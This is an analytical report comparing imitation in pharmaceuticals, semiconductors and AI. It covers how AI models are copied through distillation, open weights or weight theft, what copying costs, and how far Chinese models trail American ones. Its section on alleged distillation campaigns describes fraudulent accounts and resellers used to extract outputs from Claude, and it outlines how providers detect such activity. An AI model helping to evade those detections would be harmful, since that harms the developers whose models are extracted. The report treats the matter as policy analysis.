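Simple drugs are among the easiest advanced products to copy. Aspirin has 21 atoms, and any competent chemist can work out how they are arranged and make exactly the same molecule. Most pills contain "small molecules" like this, though usually somewhat larger. Biological drugs are far larger, and living cells have to make them. The antibody adalimumab, which AbbVie sells as Humira for arthritis and other diseases, has about 20,000 atoms. Small changes in the cells or in how a factory grows them can change the product. A copier has to develop its own cells and process without seeing the originals, so it ends up with a very similar drug, called a biosimilar, instead of an identical one.

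The US Federal Trade Commission compared the two kinds of copy in 2009:

| | Copy of a small molecule (generic) | Copy of a biological drug (biosimilar) |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $1–5 million | $100–200 million |
| Development time | 3–5 years | 8–10 years |
| Competitors | Often ten or more for a popular drug | Two or three expected per drug |

Approval rules account for part of this gap. Before 1984, generic makers often had to repeat expensive trials to show that a drug worked. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let them show instead that their copy contained the same active ingredient and reached the blood in the same way, which usually takes a small study in healthy volunteers. Generics have since risen from about 19 per cent of American prescriptions to about 90 per cent. Congress created a similar route for biosimilars only in 2010, and that route required much more evidence.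 In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed dropping one large trial for many biosimilars. It said the trial cost $24 million on average and took one to three years.

The law also determines when copying can start. Patents protect drugs better than most products, as research managers reported in the surveys of the 1980s. A separate rule bars competitors from relying on the original company's trial data for a set period, which in the United States is five years for a new small molecule and twelve for a biological drug. The main American patent on Humira expired in 2016, but its maker, AbbVie, had obtained more than a hundred others and settled with its challengers one by one. Biosimilars of Humira reached Europe in 2018 and the United States only in 2023.

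About nine biosimilars of Humira then went on sale in the United States within a year, far more than the two or three the Trade Commission had expected for a typical drug. Humira had earned more than $18 billion a year there, so even a small share of its sales could repay the cost of developing a copy. Less popular drugs attract far fewer copiers. In 2025 the data company IQVIA found that only about one in ten of the biological drugs due to lose protection over the next decade had a biosimilar in development. The number of copiers therefore depends on both how much a copy costs and how much it can earn.

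Good copies of the drug Humira attracted few customers at first. A year after the first biosimilar version went on sale in America, Humira still had more than 95 per cent of prescriptions, mainly because its maker, AbbVie, had deals with the companies that decide which drugs insurers cover. Generics usually take over much faster. The FDA found in 2019 that a generic with no generic rivals sold for about 39 per cent less than the original drug, and that prices fell by over 95 per cent when there were six or more generics. A pharmacist can usually swap one generic for another without asking the doctor, so their makers have little to compete on except price.

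### Chips whose factories cost more each generation

In the early decades of semiconductors, copying was quick and common. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947, and from 1952 AT&T licensed it to any company that paid a modest fee. Engineers often left to found competitors. Two leaders of Fairchild Semiconductor, for example, started Intel in 1968. *Sequential Innovation, Patents, and Imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2000) cites an estimate that Japanese firms in the 1960s took just over a year on average to bring out a commercial copy of a new semiconductor.

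Bessen and Maskin also explain why so much copying didn't stop firms from doing research. Suppose a research project costs 15, has a 50 per cent chance of success, and leads to a product worth 100. If a rival copies the product for free, each firm earns 40. When one firm does research, the other can wait and copy. If the second firm did research too, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 50 to 75 per cent. That increase is worth 10 to the second firm (25 per cent of 40), which is less than the cost of 15, so it waits.

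If every success also opens the way to the next product, the second firm's research improves its chances of reaching all the later products as well, and with these numbers it does better to do its own research. In general, if p is the chance of success, v the product's value, s each firm's share and c the cost, the second firm does research on a single product only if s × (p − p²) × v is greater than c. With a long series of products, it does so if s × p × v is greater than c, which is easier to satisfy. The model assumes that a firm must sell the current generation to invent the next. This seems realistic for chips, but it also means that a firm that misses a generation may find it very hard to return.

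Many chipmakers did miss a generation. They name each generation after a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), with smaller numbers for newer generations, although the number no longer measures any particular part. The table shows how many firms eventually made logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations, in each generation. The factories differ in size, so their announced costs show only a rough trend.

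| Generation | First large-scale production | Firms that reached it | Example of a factory's announced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2003–04 | Nearly 20 | $2.4 billion (AMD, Dresden) |
| 32/28 nm | 2009–11 | About 8 | $4.2 billion (GlobalFoundries, New York) |
| 16/14 nm | 2014–15 | 6: Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC | More than $5 billion (Intel, Arizona) |
| 10/7 nm | About 2018 | 4: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | $6 billion for one production line (Samsung, South Korea) |
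| 5 nm | 2020 | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | About $17 billion (TSMC, Taiwan) |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 3: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | About $20 billion (TSMC, Taiwan) |

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, gave up on 7 nm in 2018 after years of work because too few customers would have paid for it. UMC of Taiwan stopped trying to make the newest generations of chips at about the same time. Both still make large numbers of older or more specialised chips. The companies that left the frontier mostly became followers or changed business, so the industry has many more chipmakers than the bottom row shows.

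The number of companies that design chips grew while the number that make the best ones fell. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) is a "foundry", meaning it makes chips to other companies' designs, so a small company can use one of the world's most expensive factories without owning it.

TSMC and Samsung both started well behind the leading chipmakers. A Taiwanese government institute licensed chipmaking technology from RCA, an American electronics company, in 1976 and sent engineers to RCA to learn it. When TSMC opened in 1987, the government owned almost half of it, and the Dutch company Philips supplied further technology in return for a large stake. TSMC moved ahead of Intel around 2018, about thirty years after opening, when Intel's next generation of chipmaking technology was years late.

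Samsung caught up faster, in memory chips. In 1983 it licensed a design from the American company Micron, bought manufacturing know-how from Sharp in Japan and hired Korean engineers who had worked in the United States. It lost money for several years, but the rest of the Samsung group could absorb the losses, and by 1992 it was one of the first to develop the next generation of memory. Both companies could also buy machines from the same suppliers as their rivals, so they did not have to learn to build their own.

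SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has had people and money but not the best machines. Its founder, a Texas Instruments veteran, recruited heavily from TSMC after starting SMIC in 2000. TSMC sued over trade secrets, and SMIC settled in 2009 by giving TSMC $200 million and a stake in SMIC. SMIC made its first 14 nm chips in 2019 and 7 nm chips by about 2022, both roughly four or five years after the leaders. The leaders make their newest chips with extreme ultraviolet machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls prevent SMIC from buying them. SMIC has to print some layers in several steps with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips.

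SMIC is nevertheless doing very well in 2026. In August it was China's only foundry at the 7 nm level, and its factories were running at 93.7 per cent of capacity (James 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). Its third-quarter revenue was $3.19 billion, 90.8 per cent of it from China (Ma 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC has nearly caught up with Samsung's foundry business in revenue, though TSMC is far ahead of both (MPAK 2026, *Китайская SMIC почти догнала Samsung*).

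The revenue of SMIC, a Chinese foundry, is a poor guide to its technical position because its customers in China have few alternatives. Hsiao (2026) writes in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries have shown they can make money on older generations of chips, but have not closed the gap in the most advanced chips or in the machines for making and measuring them. Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese companies design AI chips and depend on SMIC to make them, and that the shortage of factory capacity limits these companies more immediately than their ability to design does.

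### How closely does AI resemble these industries?

AI has something in common with each of these industries, but no single one matches it well.

| Feature | Large airliners | Drugs | Advanced logic chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the product reveal how it was made? | Partly. A rival can measure the parts but may not learn why they are that way | Almost fully for small molecules, much less for biological drugs | Partly. A microscope shows the structure but not all the factory steps | Partly. A model's answers can help train a copy, but they don't disclose its training data or methods |
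| Know-how held by people | Very important, and spread across thousands of engineers | Minor for small molecules, important for biological drugs | Very important, though hiring and licensing can transfer much of it | Important, but researchers publish a lot and often change employers |
| Equipment controlled by few suppliers | Yes, especially engines | Mostly not | Yes, with one supplier of the most advanced printing machines | Yes for chips, but developers can rent computing power |
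| Cost of each new generation | Several billion dollars or more | Often over $1 billion for a new drug, and $1–200 million for a copy | About $20 billion for one factory | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model |
| State support | Decisive for Airbus and COMAC | Mainly through patents and approval rules | Decisive for TSMC's start and important for SMIC | Growing, but private money pays for most leading American models |

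AI looks different from modern fighters on know-how. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) write in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* that China's AI researchers benefited from openly published papers and algorithms, and from researchers returning from abroad. They measured how far Chinese papers trailed American ones in taking up new topics and found that the lag had disappeared by 2018, although American research still scored higher on measures of quality. This shows that Chinese researchers had the knowledge to follow closely, but it is weaker evidence of whether Chinese companies could build an equally good model, because the study measured research topics rather than products.

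The aircraft comparison works best for a developer that wants to build its own next model, because that requires a team that knows how to fit data, software and hardware together. It works badly for a model that already exists, because anyone who steals the weights needs only computers to run it, while a thief with a fighter's blueprints still has to learn how to build the plane. An AI developer also doesn't have to supply decades of spare parts and repairs, a need that makes airlines cautious about new suppliers.

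Drugs are a useful guide to how cheaper copies can bring in more competitors, but a drug that sold well ten years ago can still sell well today. Biosimilar makers can therefore spend eight years on a copy and still find a market. If an AI developer took even two years to copy a leading model, few customers would want the copy at the original price. AI also has no equivalent of the patent expiry date, which lets drug copiers know when to be ready.

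The fall from nearly twenty leading chipmakers to three is the strongest precedent against expecting many frontier AI developers, since both industries must spend heavily on each new generation. But a chipmaker has to keep a factory full for years to recover its cost, whereas an AI developer can rent computers for a training run and later use them for something else. A follower in AI can also learn from a leader's product by asking it questions, while a chipmaker such as SMIC can't learn how to make a 3 nm chip by running programs on one.

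## How is an AI model copied, and what does the copy lack?

A follower can copy an AI model by learning the ideas behind it, by starting from published weights, by training on its outputs, or by stealing its weights. These routes differ mainly in how much work remains afterwards.

| Route | What the follower gets | What it still has to pay for | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ideas and departing staff | Methods, and the knowledge that they work | Data, experiments and the whole training run | Details that nobody wrote down |
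| Open weights | A complete model | Computers to run it, and any further training | The data and methods needed to build the next one |
| Distillation | Examples of the model's behaviour | A base model, the work of filtering the examples, and further training | Abilities that the examples don't cover |
| Theft of weights | A complete closed model | Computers to run it | The data and methods, and the freedom to sell it openly |

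### Ideas, open weights and theft

Sometimes the most useful thing a follower learns is that a method works. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that some of them used several times less computing power. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about the system was public.

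Researchers who change employers can supply details that papers leave out. But they move in both directions, and leading developers read followers' papers, so the leaders learn from followers too. A follower also has to do its own training. Even if it fully understood a new method on the day a rival released it, a three-month training run would leave it three months behind. Epoch AI finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could get the answers from others.

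Open weights let a follower skip that training run. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. A company that does this gets the whole model, but it doesn't learn how to make a better one, and it needs enough chips to serve its customers. Moonshot lacked the capacity to meet demand for its own model, Kimi K3, so it paused new subscriptions, according to the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

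A follower could also copy a closed model by stealing its weights. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. But there is no well-documented public case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model, and the accusations of 2026 are nearly all about distillation.

### How distillation works

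In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The developer collects questions or tasks, sends them to the teacher, and saves the answers. It throws out wrong or badly written answers and trains the student to predict the rest. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model.

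Collecting the answers is often easy. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that finding good tasks is now often the hardest part of distillation, and that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. Lambert helped build Olmo 3, an American model whose developers published their data and methods.

The mathematics depends on what the teacher reveals. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. If the developer has only the teacher's text, it adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

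L(text) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token the teacher generated at position t, and q is the probability the student assigned to that token. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student assigned it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability was 0.9. The loss is therefore low when the student is likely to generate the same tokens as the teacher.

If the developer can also see the teacher's probabilities, it can train the student to match all of them:

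L(probabilities) = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to v at position t. The sum is zero only when the two models' probabilities match for every token.

Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "The bridge is" and gives "old" a probability of 60 per cent, "long" 30 per cent and "closed" 10 per cent. Its text contains only one of these words, such as "old". Its probabilities also show that "long" was a reasonable choice and "closed" a possible one. With enough samples, the student can learn the same probabilities from text alone, because the teacher writes "long" 30 per cent of the time. But the teacher almost never gives the same lengthy answer twice, so a developer that has only text needs many more examples to teach the student as much.

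Closed services usually return only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Matching the full probabilities through them is therefore "not actually possible", according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an earlier article in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Most providers also hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which is some of the most useful text for training a student model. Leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and they have access to both the full probabilities and the reasoning.

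### Does the copy learn the ability or just the style?

In 2023, copies seemed to acquire mostly the original model's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the copies' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the copies did little better than the models they started from, unless the training examples closely resembled the test. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. Using a larger base model helped more than adding training examples.

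DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025. It used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, most of them with the full reasoning written out, and trained several smaller models on the text alone. Epoch AI gives the scores of four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
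|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so even the largest student was about a twentieth of its size. The students kept most of the teacher's ability on easier problems but less of it on harder ones. On the science test, the smallest student scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four choices.

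DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by practice alone, without R1's examples. That model scored 47 per cent on the competition problems, against 72.6 per cent for the one trained on the examples. For a small model, copying a strong teacher worked much better than practice alone. These results probably overstate what a rival could gain by copying a closed model, because DeepSeek owned R1 and could use all of its reasoning.

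Two experiments from 2026 used teachers whose inner workings the developer couldn't see. In one, *D-Skill* (2026), another model compared how teacher and student had handled the same tasks, then wrote instructions for the student to read before it started. The student's weights didn't change. On spreadsheets, simulated household chores and chess puzzles, the instructions closed 75 to 95 per cent of the gap between student and teacher. They helped much less when the weaker student wrote them itself. Written advice can improve how a model plans or checks its work, but it can't give the model deeper calculation or perception. Because the gap closed so easily, it probably had more to do with method than with underlying ability, so the result may not carry over to harder tasks.

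Few of these experiments are large. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a study of what student models learn from teacher models, notes that researchers commonly train each large student only once because of the cost. Small differences between methods may therefore be due to chance.

Broad knowledge still seems harder to copy than particular skills. Epoch AI reports that people preferred GPT-5 to its small version, GPT-5-mini, only about 56 per cent of the time, but OpenAI's small models often do worse on tests that require recalling many facts. As in 2023, the copy looks closer to the original in conversation than on tests of knowledge.

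A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can overtake the original if its developer keeps training it. Interconnects says that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and suggests that good distillation from Opus was a large part of the reason.

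### Why copies fail more often on long tasks

Developers increasingly sell agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and testing it. Small differences in reliability matter much more in this kind of work. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of success is the reliability per step multiplied by itself 200 times:

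0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right finishes 13 per cent of the tasks, while one that gets 99.9 per cent right finishes 82 per cent. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

The calculation is too pessimistic because real agents can notice and correct mistakes. If a model makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps but corrects nine out of ten of them, only 0.1 per cent of steps end in a lasting error. Its success rate then rises from 13 to 82 per cent, the same as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

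A good teacher seldom makes mistakes, so its answers contain few examples of recovering from them. The student learns what to do in the situations the teacher reached. After its own first mistake, it may be in a situation that none of its examples covered, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem for robots and game players in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) and showed that a student's total errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. A student that makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of familiar situations averages 0.2 mistakes in 200 steps if it recovers at once, but about 19 if it never recovers and gets every later step wrong. Most students should fall between these extremes.

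### How practice can repair a copy, and what it costs

Reinforcement learning addresses this problem by training the student on its own attempts. The student tries a task many times, a program checks the results, and an algorithm makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The student therefore encounters the situations its own mistakes create and can learn to recover from them.

Practice works badly if the student almost never succeeds. At 95 per cent reliability per step, a model would complete a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts, so it would have hardly any successes to learn from. At 99 per cent, it would succeed about once in seven or eight attempts. Copying a teacher can quickly raise a student from 95 to 99 per cent, and the student can then improve through practice.

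Beren (2026) similarly argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that copied examples mainly give training a quick start, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. The examples aren't strictly necessary even as a start. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and its score on the competition mathematics test rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. The finished R1, which did start from examples, reached 79.8 per cent and wrote more readable answers.

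One experiment on long tasks compared imitation and practice directly. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student could consult a stronger closed model during training but had to take the final test alone. Students trained in four ways scored as follows:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Consulted the adviser, then used what it learned to score its own attempts | 59.8 |
| Consulted the adviser and imitated the resulting answers | 55.4 |
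| Learned from its own successes, without an adviser | 52.1 |
| Consulted the adviser and practised, with no distillation | 47.5 |

The student did better with imitation than working alone, but it did best when the adviser judged the student's own attempts. That method beat imitation by only 4.4 points. The result fits the theory but doesn't show that copied text is useless for long tasks.

A follower still has to pay for its own model's practice. Interconnects points out that writing the attempts takes up most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning, and that another model's attempts can't replace those of the model being trained. If that model makes 100 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, with 200 steps per attempt and 1,000 tokens per step, it writes 200 billion tokens. At $4.40 per million, the list price of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, one round would cost $880,000. Developers run many rounds,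 and they also need realistic tasks, software for the agent to work in, and checks that it can't cheat. Beren thinks these are harder to get right than the initial examples. A leader's answers help with the examples but much less with the tasks, software and checks.

### What American companies and agencies allege

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to US senators in June about a larger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

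| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Abilities said to be the target |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Software engineering, reasoning and long tasks |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and using software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, reasoning, vision and operating computers |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and avoiding politically sensitive replies |

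In October the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, put the total at 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. Its report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), takes these figures from Anthropic's two disclosures, so they don't confirm Anthropic's count. The report describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

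The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student learned. Interconnects guesses that each exchange in the February campaigns contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That would be enough to improve a model noticeably, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of this kind of training text. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably too few to matter much, at least for the model it was then building.

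Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies reached the model through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and mixed them with ordinary customers' traffic. OpenAI made similar complaints to Congress about DeepSeek, according to Just Security, an online law and security journal. Providers respond by checking who their customers are, looking for large volumes of similar requests, sharing warnings with one another and trying to make outputs less useful for training. A million similar requests may come from a customer copying the model or from a bank processing documents. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that misuse detection has had mixed success and that providers have to balance it against easy access.

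The strongest official accusation came in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say the campaigns took billions of tokens from several American developers, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

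In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents on distillation in China. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that Chinese policy encourages it as a way to get AI into factories but doesn't tell companies to copy American models. This is good evidence that the practice is common. But in several of the examples, researchers used older OpenAI models to train fairly small models, so these examples are much weaker evidence of how the best Chinese models reached their level.

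### Denials, and borrowing in the other direction

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the September accusations, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Reuters reports that Chinese officials had told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. The officials said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

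China's commerce ministry also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In one clear example, the American developer Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, after doing the earlier training independently, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. This was lawful because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors. American companies disagree among themselves about distillation. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the signatories of a July letter defending it as an essential technique, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

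The argument over Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell copying from original work. In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of building K3 with outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) saw no evidence for the accusation, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped. The agencies nevertheless repeated the accusation in September.

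Outsiders have few ways to settle such a dispute. Some Chinese models have called themselves Claude, which suggests that they trained on Claude's text but doesn't show how much they gained from it. Such text is also common on the web. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train V3, the base model for R1, on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The obvious test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed data, but only the accused company could do that.

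An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The second account fits the experiments better, because a follower that could only copy answers would struggle with long tasks. Distillation could still save a follower a lot of time and money, even if it isn't the main source of the follower's ability.

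### How much does it cost to copy a model?

The best-known cost figure for a follower comes from DeepSeek, which reported that training V3 cost $5.576 million, the price of renting the chips for the final training. Taboga adds about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. Estimates for other training runs are far higher, at $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3's reported cost is 7, 3 and 3 per cent of these figures, respectively. For the 48 products that Mansfield's team studied, the cost of imitation averaged about 65 per cent of the cost of innovation.

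The two sets of ratios measure different things. Mansfield counted everything needed to bring a copy to market, including research and factories. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of serving customers and, as the company said, its earlier research and failed experiments. The estimates for GPT-4, Llama and Gemini also cover only computing, so adding the missing costs would raise both sides of the ratio, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

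A later developer also pays less even if it copies nothing, because chips and training methods improve. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by two-thirds a year, a cost of $79 million would fall to about $12 million in the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and V3. On that assumption, most of V3's apparent cost advantage over GPT-4 comes from being developed later.

The American agencies object instead that DeepSeek's figure is misleading because it excludes "the true cost of the data" obtained by distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies give no independent estimate of that cost. Many of the models the agencies list as DeepSeek's targets, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after V3 and R1, so distilling them could have helped only with later versions.

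The "true cost" could mean what DeepSeek paid for the answers or what an American company spent to build a model that could write them. Only what DeepSeek paid is a cost of imitation, because a copier saves money by not having to build the original. DeepSeek's low cost is better evidence that copying is cheap if the agencies are right that V3 relied on distillation. Otherwise, it mostly shows that DeepSeek's engineers were efficient.

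Buying a teacher model's answers costs much less than building the model. If each of Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, they would total 288 to 720 billion tokens. At $25 per million, the list price for text written by Claude Opus 4.8, they would cost $7 million to $18 million. The real cost was probably lower, since many of the tokens would be in questions, which are priced lower than answers.

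The largest unknown is how much research a follower has to repeat. Suppose a leader spends $400 million on a new model, including experiments and staff, and a follower spends $10 million on answers from the leader's model and $40 million on its own final training. If the follower needs another $20 million of research, it spends 18 per cent as much as the leader. If it needs $150 million of research, it spends 50 per cent as much. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs by several times but probably not by ten, which would fit the lower half of that range.

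A ratio of 15 to 50 per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for an experienced developer trying to match a leader's general ability. The ratio would be lower for a single narrow skill, such as one kind of mathematics, and close to zero for a company that only downloads open weights. It would be higher for a newcomer without researchers or access to chips.

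## How far behind are the followers?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best followers four to eight months behind the frontier. The lag shrank quickly until early 2025 and has been fairly steady since. These estimates are only as reliable as the tests they use, and followers tend to look closest to the frontier on the tests their developers know best.

### How to measure a lag

A follower's lag is the number of months between when a frontier model first reached a given level of ability and when the follower did. Repeating the measurement at higher levels gives a series of lags.

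A scale that covers several years is hard to find, because a test that was difficult in 2023 is too easy in 2026. To build its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimates a single ability for each model, along with each test's difficulty and how sharply scores on it rise with ability. It chooses the estimates that together best fit the known scores. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

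The table shows how long Chinese developers took to reach levels that American models had set.

| Level set by | Date | First Chinese model to reach it | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | (not named) | May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 9 months |
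| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 months |

The first lag is Epoch AI's figure, and the next four are calculated from its score for each model. The last uses a provisional score for Kimi K3, which *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01, derives from early test results. Any row could be wrong by a few months, because the scores are uncertain and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by only about 14 points a year since September 2024. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from 148 to 159.

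Epoch's published averages use a slightly different method. For each day, Epoch takes the best follower's score and calculates how long ago the frontier was last at that level. This lag measures how far behind followers are now. The forecast time for them to match today's leader can be much longer. scaling01 put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, but expected Chinese models to take about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

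### What the estimates show

Epoch's first detailed study, *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024), found that the best open models matched closed ones after a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now publish estimates too. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July.

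| Comparison | Period or model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed | Up to 2024 | 5–22 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |
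| Chinese and American | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Chinese and American | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Chinese and American | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4–5 months | scaling01 |

Open-weight models trail by three or four months and Chinese models by seven, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Much of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats near ties. In its 2026 study of open-weight models, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test scores. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The study of Chinese models was stricter than the 5 per cent rule, allowing a shortfall of only one point. The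 open-weight series also includes American models such as Meta's Llama, which were among the best open models in 2023 and 2024.

### Is the gap closing?

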